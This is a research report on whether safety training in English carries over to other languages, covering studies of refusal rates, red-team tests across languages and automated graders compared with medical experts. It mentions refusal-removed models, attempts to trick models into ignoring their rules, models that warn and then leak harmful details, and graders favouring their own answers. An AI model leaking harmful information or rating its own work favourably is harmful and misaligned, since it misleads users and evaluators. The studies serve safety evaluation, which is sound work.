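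### How preference training works

Krasnodębska and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training. It starts with two identical copies of the model. One copy stays frozen as a reference, while the other changes during training. For each harmful request, the procedure computes how probable each copy finds the refusal and the harmful answer. It then measures how far the refusal has gained on the harmful answer since training began:

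margin = β × [ln(P_new(refusal) / P_old(refusal)) − ln(P_new(harmful answer) / P_old(harmful answer))].

P_old is the frozen copy's probability, and P_new is the changing copy's. With a smaller β, the model has to move further from the frozen copy to reach the same margin. Krasnodębska and colleagues set β to 0.1. The procedure then adjusts the changing copy's parameters to reduce

loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^(−margin))).

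The two copies start out identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the refusal 1,000 times as likely and the harmful answer one-thousandth as likely, the difference between the logarithms is 13.8, the margin is 1.38 and the loss is 0.22. Factors this large are normal, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its words. Raising the probability of each word in a 100-word answer by about 7% makes the whole answer about 1,000 times as likely. Adjustments get smaller as the margin grows, so training concentrates on requests where the refusal has gained least.

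The formula contains nothing specific to Slovenian, so training on English pairs changes a model's Slovenian answers only because the model uses the same parameters to produce text in both languages.

### Harmful answers before and after

The table gives average rates of harmful answers, in per cent. The six lower-resource languages, by the paper's definition, are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

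| Training | Pairs | 8B, all 12 languages | 8B, six lower-resource | 70B, all 12 languages | 70B, six lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 0 | 59.4 | 59.0 | 67.9 | 68.7 |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 9.1 |
| Six higher-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
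| Meta's released version | – | 10.3 | 18.5 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

English-only training removed about 96% of the 8B model's harmful answers and 92% of the 70B model's, but Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that it is not enough to make a model safe in other languages.

The 70B model's results support them. After English-only training, this model still answered 19.8% of harmful requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, compared with 1.5% and 0.7% after training in all 12 languages. With 1,400 requests per language, random variation in which requests were chosen would explain only about 2 percentage points of these differences. But the Slovenian rate was 73.3% before training, so training on English pairs removed nearly three quarters of the harmful answers even in the language where it worked worst.

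The 8B results give much less reason to think training in English isn't enough. English-only training left fewer harmful answers than training in all 12 languages, although the paper's text describes the 12-language training as best for both models. Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on each of the other 11 languages separately, with the same number of pairs. In seven of those languages, English training worked better than training in the language itself. In Latvian, for example, the model answered 6.2% of harmful requests after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training. Training carried over much less well in the opposite direction. The model trained in Latvian still answered 35.0% of harmful requests in English.

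The comparison for the 70B model is hard to interpret because the 12-language set is 12 times as large as the English one. Training on only the six higher-resource languages used six times as many pairs as English-only training but still left a harmful-answer rate of 11.1% in Slovenian. Adding the six lower-resource languages, which include Slovenian, doubled the data and cut the rate to 1.5%. This suggests that including Slovenian matters more than the number of pairs, but a set of 2,889 pairs spread over all 12 languages would have been a better test.

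### Refusals in the wrong language

The 8B model often refused in the wrong language. After English-only training, it replied in Slovak to only 23% of Slovak requests, down from 74%, and in German to 45% of German requests, down from 88%. The 70B model nearly always used the language of the request. This difference may help explain why the 70B model did worse in Slovenian and Slovak. If the 8B model switched to English, it could use the refusals it had just learned, while the 70B model had to produce them in the user's language.

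The low rates may also partly reflect a loss of ability, since a model that writes poorly in a language is unlikely to give useful instructions for a crime in it. An automated grader scored responses to 50 everyday writing tasks per language, such as making a polite request. In the six lower-resource languages, the English-only 8B model averaged 1.1 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 2.7 for Meta's released version.

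### Doubts about the labels and the starting point

All these rates depend on automated labels. Two classifiers labeled each answer, and GPT-4o-mini decided when they disagreed. The same classifiers had helped select the training pairs, so the models learned to give the kind of answer these classifiers accept.

A researcher checked 100 training pairs per language using machine translation. All 1,200 preferred answers were safe refusals, but only about 81% of the rejected answers were dangerous, and in German only 57%. The classifiers may therefore label some harmless answers as harmful, which would make the reported rates too high. The researcher did not check the retrained models' answers. The paper also gives two different Polish rates for Meta's released 8B model, 2.3% and 13.2%, so small differences in the table deserve little weight.

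The evidence for the main pattern is stronger. English-only training reduced the 8B model's average rate of toxic output from 18.1% to 1.0% on one existing test and from 19.3% to 3.0% on another.

Safety training in English may also carry over to other languages less easily than these results suggest. Meta had trained both models to refuse before other developers removed that behaviour. If traces remained, the English pairs may have revived old refusals instead of teaching new ones.

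Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, avoided this problem by starting with a Qwen model trained only on raw text. They trained two versions on the same 60,000 instructions in six languages, then added 20,000 English safety examples for one and 20,000 ordinary instructions for the other. Both versions answered harmless questions that sound dangerous. The version without safety training was more helpful in 57.9% of the English comparisons scored by GPT-5-mini, but in only 39.5% to 43.8% of those in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. Yoon and colleagues take this to mean that the safety training was less active outside English. The test does not measure how often either version gives harmful answers, but it suggests that refusals may spread less easily across languages in a model that has never learned them before.

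### Knowledge scores in the same models

Krasnodębska and colleagues also ran Global MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, before and after safety training, so readers can compare refusals and knowledge in the same models. The table shows the 70B model's results before and after English-only training, in per cent.

| Language | Harmful answers, before | Harmful answers, after | Global MMLU, before | Global MMLU, after |
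|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.1 | 0.1 | 80.9 | 80.9 |
| Spanish | 76.2 | 0.2 | 76.6 | 76.4 |
| Portuguese | 74.2 | 1.4 | 76.5 | 76.2 |
| Italian | 66.7 | 3.7 | 75.7 | 75.5 |
| French | 55.1 | 0.4 | 74.6 | 74.6 |
| German | 49.8 | 1.4 | 73.9 | 73.7 |
| Czech | 70.1 | 3.2 | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| Polish | 88.9 | 2.1 | 71.8 | 71.9 |
| Lithuanian | 50.4 | 8.2 | 61.3 | 61.3 |

The harmful-answer rate fell by at least 42 points in every language, while no knowledge score changed by more than 0.4 points. The model was 19.6 points less accurate in Lithuanian than in English both before and after training. The 8B model's average over all the languages tested, including Chinese and Korean, stayed at 52.4%.

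In these models, safety training in English carried over to other languages, but knowledge in those languages stayed the same. The scores show that a developer can restore refusals in Lithuanian without closing the Lithuanian knowledge gap. They don't show whether new facts taught in English would carry over to Lithuanian, because the training pairs contained refusals and no medical or legal lessons.

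*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tests whether facts learned in English carry over to Persian. It tests a model after removing Persian text about the subjects of the questions from its training data, so that correct Persian answers would have to draw on facts learned in English. The model scored 39.9% on the paper's measure of transfer, meaning that some of what it had learned in English was accessible in Persian, but most was not. This figure can't be compared directly with the 92% fall in harmful answers because the models, languages and measures are different, but it suggests that facts carry over less completely than safety training does.

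### One behaviour and many facts

A plausible reason for the difference is that refusing is one general behaviour. The same refusal can serve for many different requests, whereas no single sentence could answer all 1,400 medical questions. For example, gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, almost always declined with the same short English sentence, and its harmful-answer rate was below 2% in all 12 of RefusEU's languages.

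Domain accuracy depends on many separate facts, and learning one seldom teaches a model another. For example, a model can't work out the German threshold for treating osteoporosis from the American one. Some facts, like the details of the Sarwadharma inscription, are missing from English text, so training in English can't teach them.

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) looked for evidence of a shared safety behaviour inside three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten higher-resource languages but only 43.9% in six lower-resource ones, including Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba. Yet a signal of harmfulness taken from the higher-resource languages also separated harmful from harmless requests in the lower-resource ones. The signal scored above 0.85 in most of the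 23 languages tested, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The signal was present but often too weak to trigger a refusal. One or two labelled examples of each kind in the new language were often enough to set a better threshold for it, though this worked less well for Llama than for the other two models. A few local examples can help a lot when the model already has most of what it needs to refuse, but two examples could not teach it Thai social security law.

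### Swahili, Yoruba and other African languages

RefusEU's lower-resource languages are all European, and the evidence from other regions is less encouraging. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the research, reports that studies have repeatedly found weaker refusals in lower-resource languages. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found that safety data in higher-resource languages helped in other languages, but did so reliably only when training also included data in those languages.

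The clearest failure comes from Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*. They gave Qwen3-8B the same kind of preference training as in RefusEU, in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. In two languages not in the training data, the harmful-answer rate fell from 14.0% to 8.9% for Italian but stayed at 94.9% for Swahili.

Qin and colleagues propose a different method that needs no written answers in any language. One copy of the model receives a harmful request in both English and another language, reasons in English and replies in the other language. A second copy receives only the non-English version and learns to imitate the first, so the model's own English refusals guide the training. Qin and colleagues report that this made models safer than the existing methods they compared it with, including in languages outside the training data.

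Newer commercial models can be nearly as safe in African languages as in English. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models in ten African languages, including Amharic and Zulu, with requests set in the countries where people speak them. Each scenario included both harmless and harmful requests, and native speakers checked the labels. GPT-5.6 Sol graded each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it handled the risk and, separately, for the quality of its language.

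| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

All four models lost more points for language quality than for safety. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 2.1 points for safety and 12.8 for language. *HealMed* similarly found that Swahili answers had bad terminology far more often than low safety scores. The grader comes from the same developer as Luna and may have favoured it. The English versions describe the same local situations, so the comparison shows the effect of language but not whether local situations are harder than Western ones.

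Azime and colleagues also found that many answers to harmful requests were unhelpful only because they were incomplete or garbled. A test that counts every unhelpful reply as a refusal would make a weak model look safe. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found the same problem in Yoruba. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Aya 101 refused none of the Yoruba prompts, though they had refused many English ones. Where they still produced little harmful content, it was usually because they had not understood the request. This kind of safety could disappear as a model gets better at Yoruba, though Gemini 2.0 Flash understood the prompts well and still gave few harmful answers.

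### When the wording is local

People may also phrase a harmful request in ways a translator would not. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers first corrected machine translations of English requests, then rewrote them to fit local idiom and circumstances.

The researchers measured how much of the internal signal that marks a harmful request in English also appeared in the other languages. In models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, less than 10% of it appeared for nearly every combination of model and language. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%.

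Local wording made little difference to these results. In Llama, the Swahili figure was 27.3% for the translated requests and 27.7% for the rewritten ones. The average probability that a model would begin a standard refusal was also similar, at 1.05% and 1.15%. These small models did so badly on plain translations that local wording could hardly make their results worse. Local wording might matter more in a stronger model that handles translations well.

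The refusal probabilities are hard to interpret on their own. They cover only a list of standard refusal phrases, so they miss refusals that are worded differently or written in an unexpected language. The models also often repeated themselves or produced corrupted text, especially in Amharic.

Oppong and colleagues' results seem to contradict those of Aziz and colleagues, who found a usable signal in Swahili and Amharic. Their different measures explain part of the disagreement. Aziz and colleagues combined ten languages and tested whether harmful requests scored higher than harmless ones in the same language, a test that even a weak signal can pass. Oppong and colleagues compared the signal's strength with its strength in English alone. The measures can't explain the whole disagreement, because Oppong and colleagues found that the signal pointed the opposite way in some cases, such as Swahili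 in Mistral.

### A joint test by national institutes

In 2025, AI safety institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the answers were acceptable. People who knew each language made the final judgement, so the results don't rely on automated labels as RefusEU's do.

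On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%, and every language came within about 10–15% of English. The models were weakest against attempts to trick them into ignoring their rules, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. Japanese text is relatively plentiful, so a lack of text can't be the only cause. English was not always the safest language. On privacy, it scored about 8% lower than the best other language for one model and 14% lower for the other.

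In several languages, including Swahili, Malay and Mandarin, a model sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful information. Evidently, the wording of a refusal can carry over from English even when the model doesn't withhold the information. The institutes ran each test only once in most languages and had few reviewers, so they treat the figures as indicative.

### English preferences and helpful answers

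Developers also use preference training to make answers more helpful, and its effects carry over partly to other languages too. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on preferences about 50,000 prompts. When all the prompts were in English, the trained model won up to 46.3% of comparisons with the original model in languages outside the training data. Dang and colleagues count this as an improvement, because many comparisons can end in ties and a model can therefore win less than half of them but still win more than it loses. When they spread the same 50,000 prompts over five languages, the win rate rose to as much as 54.9%.

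Unlike Krasnodębska and colleagues, Dang and colleagues kept the amount of data constant, so their result supports the view that using several languages is itself beneficial, at least for helpfulness.

A developer may not need local people to supply these preferences. *CroCo* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) used a scoring model trained only on English preferences to rank EuroLLM-9B's answers in seven languages, then trained EuroLLM-9B to prefer the higher-ranked ones. On open-ended tasks, the trained model beat its earlier version in all seven languages, winning between 53.8% of comparisons in Danish and 58.4% in Dutch. As with RefusEU, the training improved the model's responses but had little effect on its average scores on tests of reading, knowledge and reasoning, which changed by at most 1.3 points in any language.

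*Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) reports a 12.72% average improvement in Llama 3's win rate from a similar approach, which uses an English-trained model to judge answers in other languages. These comparisons measure which answer a grader prefers, so a fluent answer with the wrong dose could win.

### Where safety and accuracy are linked

Safety and accuracy are related, because a model has to understand a request before it can refuse it or answer it well. Both tend to be weakest in the same languages. Among the nine languages for which RefusEU gives both knowledge scores and harmful-answer rates, Lithuanian had the lowest knowledge score and, after English-only training, the 70B model's highest harmful-answer rate. The rank correlation between low knowledge and harmful answers, calculated from the paper's figures, is 0.78 for the 70B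 model but only 0.43 for the 8B model, where 1 would mean that the two rankings match exactly. Nine languages are too few for a precise estimate.

Safety and accuracy also both tend to improve in stronger models. GPT-5.6 Luna had a small safety gap in African languages, and the best models in *HealMed* had small accuracy gaps. If better language understanding drives both improvements, they may seem independent only because refusing takes less understanding than answering correctly. A model can recognise a request for help with a poisoning from a few words, but it has to get every detail right to give the correct dose of a medicine. On this view, accuracy would eventually catch up for facts that hold everywhere, but models would still lack facts that differ between countries or that nobody has written down in a language they know well.

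Safety training can also change the quality of ordinary answers. Yoon and colleagues compared four released open models with versions whose refusals had been removed, using questions that sound dangerous but are harmless. In most cases, safety training reduced helpfulness more in other languages than in English. Refusals accounted for only part of the loss. Even when both versions answered, the safety-trained one's answer was often less practical or less complete, and sometimes less accurate. Global MMLU would not measure most of this, because the model only has to choose an option.

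The most serious objection is that a confident wrong dose is itself a safety failure. About one in six Swahili answers in *HealMed* had a low safety score, although the questions were legitimate. RefusEU has a category for specialist advice, but its requests are for help with wrongdoing, such as getting around the law, and a model should always decline them. A parent who asks in Zulu how much paracetamol a child can take needs an answer, and a refusal could leave the child untreated.

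## Whether software can replace local expert reviewers

Before anyone can measure how often a model gives a Zulu-speaking parent the wrong dose, people who read Zulu have to check the test, which can take a lot of work. For *HealMed*, two medical experts fluent in both languages checked each of the 8,000 translations made from 1,000 English items. In total, 23 physicians and other medical experts made 16,000 checks during the two-year project.

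One reviewer compared the machine translation with the English, rated its accuracy, fluency and completeness from 1 to 5, and corrected it where necessary. A second reviewer then rated the same machine translation independently, checked the corrections and fixed any remaining errors.

The machine translations were already good. They averaged 4.72 for accuracy, 4.71 for fluency and 4.88 for completeness, and the reviewers changed only 4.8% of the words. They changed 1.1% in Zulu, 1.8% in Swahili and 9.1% in Thai. The share was highest in German, at 12.1%, but that figure includes formatting repairs.

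### How a few edits can change a score

The HealMed team ran its models on both the machine-translated and the reviewed questions. On questions with fixed options, scores differed between the two versions by an average of 4.9 percentage points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu. These averages count gains and losses alike, so a model that gains 5 points on one dataset and loses 5 on another has an average difference of 5. The figures therefore don't show whether machine translation raised or lowered scores overall, or by how much.

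The share of changed words doesn't reliably show how much the edits affect scores, because a single word can change the correct answer, such as the name of the disease or the "not" in "which of these is not a symptom". Suppose reviewers edit one in ten questions and change 11% of the words in each. The average across all questions is then 1.1%, as in Zulu. If a model goes from wrong to right on half of the edited questions, its score rises by 5 points.

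Many edits concerned medical terms, and the right choice depended on local usage. The Japanese clinician the team consulted generally wanted terms in Japanese, but kept English abbreviations for blood counts, liver tests and scans. The Thai clinician kept much more English, because many technical terms have no authoritative Thai translation. When a translator spells a long chemical name in Thai letters, a Thai doctor may have to work out the English word behind it. A model may have the same difficulty, so restoring the English term could raise its score. Such edits do not always correct mistakes, so the 4.8% is not an error rate.

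Chance probably explains some of the score changes too. Each dataset has only 75 or 150 questions, and each model answered each version once. If 10% of a model's answers flipped at random between two runs, each equally likely to go from right to wrong or from wrong to right, its score on 75 questions would move by about 3 points on average without any edits. Answers also tend to vary more in languages a model handles less well, as Piratla and colleagues found. The large score changes in Zulu, where reviewers changed about one word in a hundred, are therefore weak evidence that their edits mattered. The evidence is stronger for Thai, where reviewers changed far more and the models did much better. Running the models twice on the same Zulu text would have shown how much of the change was due to chance.

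### An automated grader against medical experts

The HealMed team compared the grades that GPT-5.5 and medical experts gave to open answers in three languages. Three models answered the same 15 questions in each language, which gave 45 answers per language to score.

| Language | Experts' average, out of 5 | Grader's average, out of 5 | Scores within one point, per cent | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
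| Thai | 3.84 | 3.85 | 95.6 | 0.77 |
| Chinese | 4.36 | 3.92 | 88.9 | 0.56 |
| Japanese | 4.68 | 3.93 | 64.4 | 0.11 |

Concordance is 1 when two sets of scores are identical. It falls when the grader ranks the answers differently from the experts, and also when its scores are consistently higher or lower than theirs.

In Chinese and Japanese, the grader gave lower scores than the experts did. One Japanese question asked about the advantages and disadvantages of DNA and RNA sequencing technologies. The answer listed general points, such as speed and the difficulty of analysing the data. The expert gave it 4.6, while the grader gave it 3.8 because the answer did not compare individual technologies. A Chinese answer about adding quinoa and spirulina to fish feed got 4.2 from the expert and 3.6 from the grader, which lowered the score because the answer stated benefits with more certainty than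 the reference answer did.

The Japanese figure may make the grader look worse than it is. The experts gave most Japanese answers nearly full marks, which left little variation for the grader to match. The comparison also doesn't show how well two Japanese physicians would have agreed with each other.

More seriously, the team did not check the grader in Swahili or Zulu. These languages had the worst open answers by the grader's scores, with 47.2% of Swahili answers and 59.7% of Zulu answers below 3 out of 5. The team explains that clinicians were hard to recruit, but experts in both languages had already checked 1,000 translations each, and rating 45 answers would have added little work.

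### Higher marks in lower-resource languages

Other research suggests that a grader may be too generous in such languages. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave eight graders the same professionally translated questions and answers in 23 languages. Four graders were ordinary language models that scored answers from 1 to 5. The others were reward models, which developers train to score answers. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic tended to get the highest scores, and English, French and Italian the lowest. For the language models, the difference was about half a point.

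The usual test of a grader does not detect this bias, because the grader only has to pick the better of two answers in the same language. A grader that adds half a point to every Hindi answer still picks correctly, but a developer who uses it with one pass mark for all languages will let through more bad answers in Hindi. One reward model picked the better answer 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. With the same pass mark, it accepted 23% of English answers and 67% of Ukrainian ones.

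One test question was "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" The worse of the two answers accepted the premise. It scored −4.51 in English, below the pass mark, and +3.57 in Ukrainian, above it.

A separate pass mark for each language would help, but the software must then identify the language correctly. When Zhou and colleagues put Hindi content inside an English request, a common language detector labelled 44% of the requests as English. The lower English pass mark then applied to them, and the acceptance rate rose from 50% to 75%.

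Zhou and colleagues' finding could explain why HealMed's grader gave GPT-5.4 a higher average score in Zulu than in English, although they did not test Swahili or Zulu. If the grader scored Zulu answers too high, more of them deserved a low safety score than HealMed reports. The bias may be smaller in HealMed because its grader had a reference answer to compare with.

Newer graders are improving. *mR3* (Wijaya and Winata, 2025) presents graders trained on data in 72 languages. In a study with 20 annotators across 12 languages, people preferred these graders' reasoning, even in some languages that were not in the training data. *CroCo* (Zhang and colleagues) reports that the newer graders it used were competitive at picking the better answer in 23 languages. Both results are encouraging, but a grader can pick the better of two answers and still score answers in one language consistently too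 high or too low.

### Why several graders can make the same mistake

Having several graders vote to reduce errors did not outperform using the best single grader in one recent study. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 graders on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, including Yoruba. People had judged which answer in each pair was better, or called it a tie. On a measure that gives equal weight to the three possible verdicts, a vote among the best five graders scored 48.9%, while the best single grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 49.4%.

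Voting did not help because the graders made many of the same errors. When one of the best five was wrong, another was also wrong 69% of the time, compared with 38% overall. On 8.9% of the pairs, all five gave the same verdict and the human annotator disagreed. Some of these disagreements may be matters of taste, since only one person judged each pair and, in most of these cases, that person called a tie while the graders picked a winner.

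The graders' explanations were no better as a safeguard. Mikhailov and colleagues gave people the explanations without the answers and asked which verdict each one supported. When the grader's verdict was wrong, its explanation still supported that verdict 87% of the time. A reviewer who reads only the explanation would therefore usually miss the error.

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, asked five older models to judge answers known to be correct, in up to 20 languages per task. GPT-4o accepted 92.0% of the answers to reading questions and 85.0% of those to maths problems, but its verdicts on the same answer often differed between languages. Agreement between languages beyond chance (kappa) averaged about 0.3 across the five models and was lowest in lower-resource languages. That figure exaggerates the problem, because a few disagreements are enough to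 make kappa low when nearly every verdict is "correct".

### Where graders come close to people

Software does best on narrow tasks in higher-resource languages. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians and nine models mark 19,000 short German answers as correct or incorrect, with a reference answer provided. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' consensus at a kappa of 0.694, compared with 0.709 for a typical physician against the consensus of the others.

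But four of the five models that had also written answers gave their own answers higher marks than graders from other model families did. Physicians declined to judge more often as questions got harder, while seven of the nine model graders declined in at most 0.51% of cases, and two of the strongest never declined. If a clinic relied on the grader to pass difficult answers to a doctor, the doctor would therefore receive hardly any.

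Breaking a judgement into small questions also seems to help. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini and trained annotators checked 3,864 specific points in one model's answers and agreed on about 96% of them in English and 95% in Chinese. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a grader against physicians separately for each criterion, and cites a comparison in which the best of five graders matched clinicians on only some of 11 criteria.

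In the joint test by national institutes, Vij and colleagues compared a safety grader with human annotators in ten languages. The grader and the annotators disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin and 8.3% in French. Swahili was among the four languages with 5% or less, so the amount of text in a language does not predict how well a grader will do. The grader's most common mistake was to accept answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. One user had a lock of another person's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The answer advised consulting a lawyer but also explained what the test required, and the grader passed it.

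A later joint exercise looked at agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. The UK AI Security Institute reports that automated graders often disagreed with people in this exercise and could not reliably replace them.

Researchers often don't check automated graders against people in the languages where that check is most needed. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) examined 33 papers that used such graders. In 23 of them, the researchers had compared the grader with people or with known correct answers in at least one language, but one of these papers covered five languages and made the comparison only in English. Of the eight papers with no comparison, three used graders in lower-resource languages, including Nepali, Swahili and Yoruba.

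### The case for less review

One can reasonably argue for using fewer experts. The strongest models score only a few points lower on average in HealMed's lower-resource languages, and the experts who checked its translations found little to change. Clinicians are scarce, and confirming good translations takes them away from patients. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) suggests that automatic measures of similarity in meaning are especially useful for languages with few expert evaluators.

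The case for replacing local reviewers with software is strong for checking translations of test questions but weaker for checking advice. American advice can be translated correctly into Zulu and still not suit local conditions. An automatic similarity score may barely change when a translation drops a "not" or turns 5 mg into 50 mg, and a small average gap doesn't show how serious the remaining errors are. The most persuasive reason to use software is that clinicians are scarce, but that is mainly a reason to choose carefully what they check.

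### Which of 100 answers to review

Software can help choose which answers a reviewer checks. In the earlier invented example of 100 questions asked in English and Swahili, software could compare each pair of answers, and a reviewer who knows the subject and reads Swahili would check only the pairs that differ.

| Result | Questions | Do the answers differ? | Swahili errors found | Swahili errors missed |
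|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both languages | 72 | No | 0 | 0 |
| Right only in English | 18 | Yes | 18 | 0 |
| Right only in Swahili | 3 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong in both, with different answers | 3 | Yes | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong in both, with the same answer | 4 | No | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 24 differ | 21 | 4 |

The reviewer checks 24 answers and finds 21 of the 25 Swahili errors. Checking 24 answers at random would find about 6.

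The software that compares the answers will make mistakes too. If it missed one in ten of the real differences, the reviewer would find about 19 errors instead of 21. Training a model to give the same answer in every language could also make this method less useful. If the model's wrong answers to the three questions where they now differ became the same across languages, the reviewer would find only 18 of the 25 errors.

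The 4 shared errors also appear in the English answers, so a doctor who reads no Swahili can find them there. The same check covers every other language in which the model gives the same answer. It fails when the right answer depends on the country. For example, an American doctor would approve advice to start bowel cancer screening at 45, which could be wrong for someone in Tanzania.

### What 300 answers without an error can show

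Checking a random sample of the matching answers gives some protection against shared errors. In the example, 4 of the 76 matching answers are wrong, so a sample of 300 from a larger set with the same proportions would contain about 16 errors. The sample would not find every error, but it would show that the method was missing some.

Finding no serious errors in a sample does not show that there are none. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance that n random answers contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A reviewer who finds none in 300 random answers can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. But the rate could still be just under 1%, which would mean nearly 1,000 serious errors a month for a service that gives 100,000 answers a month. Dividing 3 by the number of answers checked gives the approximate upper limit at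 95% confidence, so lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers with no serious errors.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer notices every serious error. If the reviewer notices only 80%, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.25%. The answers must also be a random sample from actual use in the language being checked, since 300 good answers in German are little evidence of how good the answers are in Zulu. Cao and colleagues found no seriously unsafe answer among 216 in Chinese about a disease of the hip joint. Even if these had been a random sample, the rate of seriously unsafe answers could be as high as 1.4%. That limit is even less certain because the answers came from only 36 questions.

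### Dividing the work

Software can look for blank replies, answers in the wrong language, numbers that differ between versions and pairs of answers that conflict. It can also grade answers against a verified reference in languages where someone has compared its grades with professionals' grades. The German results support this for short answers, and the English and Chinese results support it for specific points. In Swahili and Zulu, the evidence so far justifies using software grades to choose what people should read first, but not to approve medical answers.

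A bilingual person without medical training can check whether a translation has kept the doses, warnings and negatives of the original. *CLINIC* (2025), a test of how far people can trust medical models, had physicians check the medical content of its questions and bilingual reviewers check the translations. This shows that dividing the work is practical, but a trial in which both groups checked the same translations would better test whether anything is lost. One risk is that a fluent speaker who has never worked in a Thai hospital might not know which terms doctors there leave in English.

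Once a bilingual reviewer has confirmed that two versions match, a doctor from any country can check the English one, but answers that depend on national rules still need a local professional. For example, a test by Vij and colleagues treated requests to copy protected works as harmful, including one concerning T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The reviewers, who were judging the Cantonese answers from the position of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired there in 2016, which even a perfect translation of the request would not have revealed.

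A reviewer can be fluent in a language without knowing the local conditions where it is spoken. HealMed's 23 experts list institutions in nine countries and territories, none in Africa. This is a small drawback for checking whether a Zulu translation matches the English, but it would matter more for judging whether advice suits a clinic in KwaZulu-Natal.

Local professionals can also write test questions instead of correcting translated ones. Bui and colleagues describe a benchmark for which native-speaking eye specialists wrote parallel questions in seven languages, taking care that the questions suited every region. This takes expert time at the start, but developers can then use the questions to test each new model.

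### What authorities ask for

US federal regulations already require human review of some machine translation in health care. *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* (eCFR, version current in July 2026) applies, roughly speaking, to health programmes that receive federal money. It requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the language is complex or technical.

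*HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*, the law firm McDermott Will & Emery's summary of a letter from the US health department, adds that an employee who merely claims to be proficient in a language does not meet the translation requirement, and that critical documents must be reviewed "as soon as practicable". That wording seems to allow a patient to receive a text before anyone has reviewed it.

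The regulation calls for a translator, not a clinician, so it covers whether two texts match but not whether the advice is right. It is also unclear how the rule would apply to a chatbot that writes directly in Spanish, since there may be no English text to compare.

In a discussion paper of August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposes testing medical devices that use generative AI on benchmarks, then confirming their performance clinically before patients are exposed to them, according to HospiMedica's *FDA Seeks Feedback on Regulating Generative AI Medical Devices*. But the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). It therefore gives developers no new duty to test a device in each language its patients use.

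RAPS's *IMDRF drafts framework on best practices for using AI in medical devices* reports that an international group of device regulators has drafted more general advice, which calls for human oversight by clinicians, patients and other users throughout the life of an AI device. Philipp and colleagues note that clinical AI may count as high-risk under the European Union's AI Act, and that EU rules on medical devices require sufficient clinical evidence for the products they cover.

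The national institutes behind the joint safety test give the most direct advice on language. Vij and colleagues suggest that developers test models with material originally written in the languages of the countries where they offer them, especially languages they officially support. They also recommend trying different graders and instructions for each dataset, and finding ways to automatically flag borderline answers for human review. These recommendations concern safety testing and are not binding.
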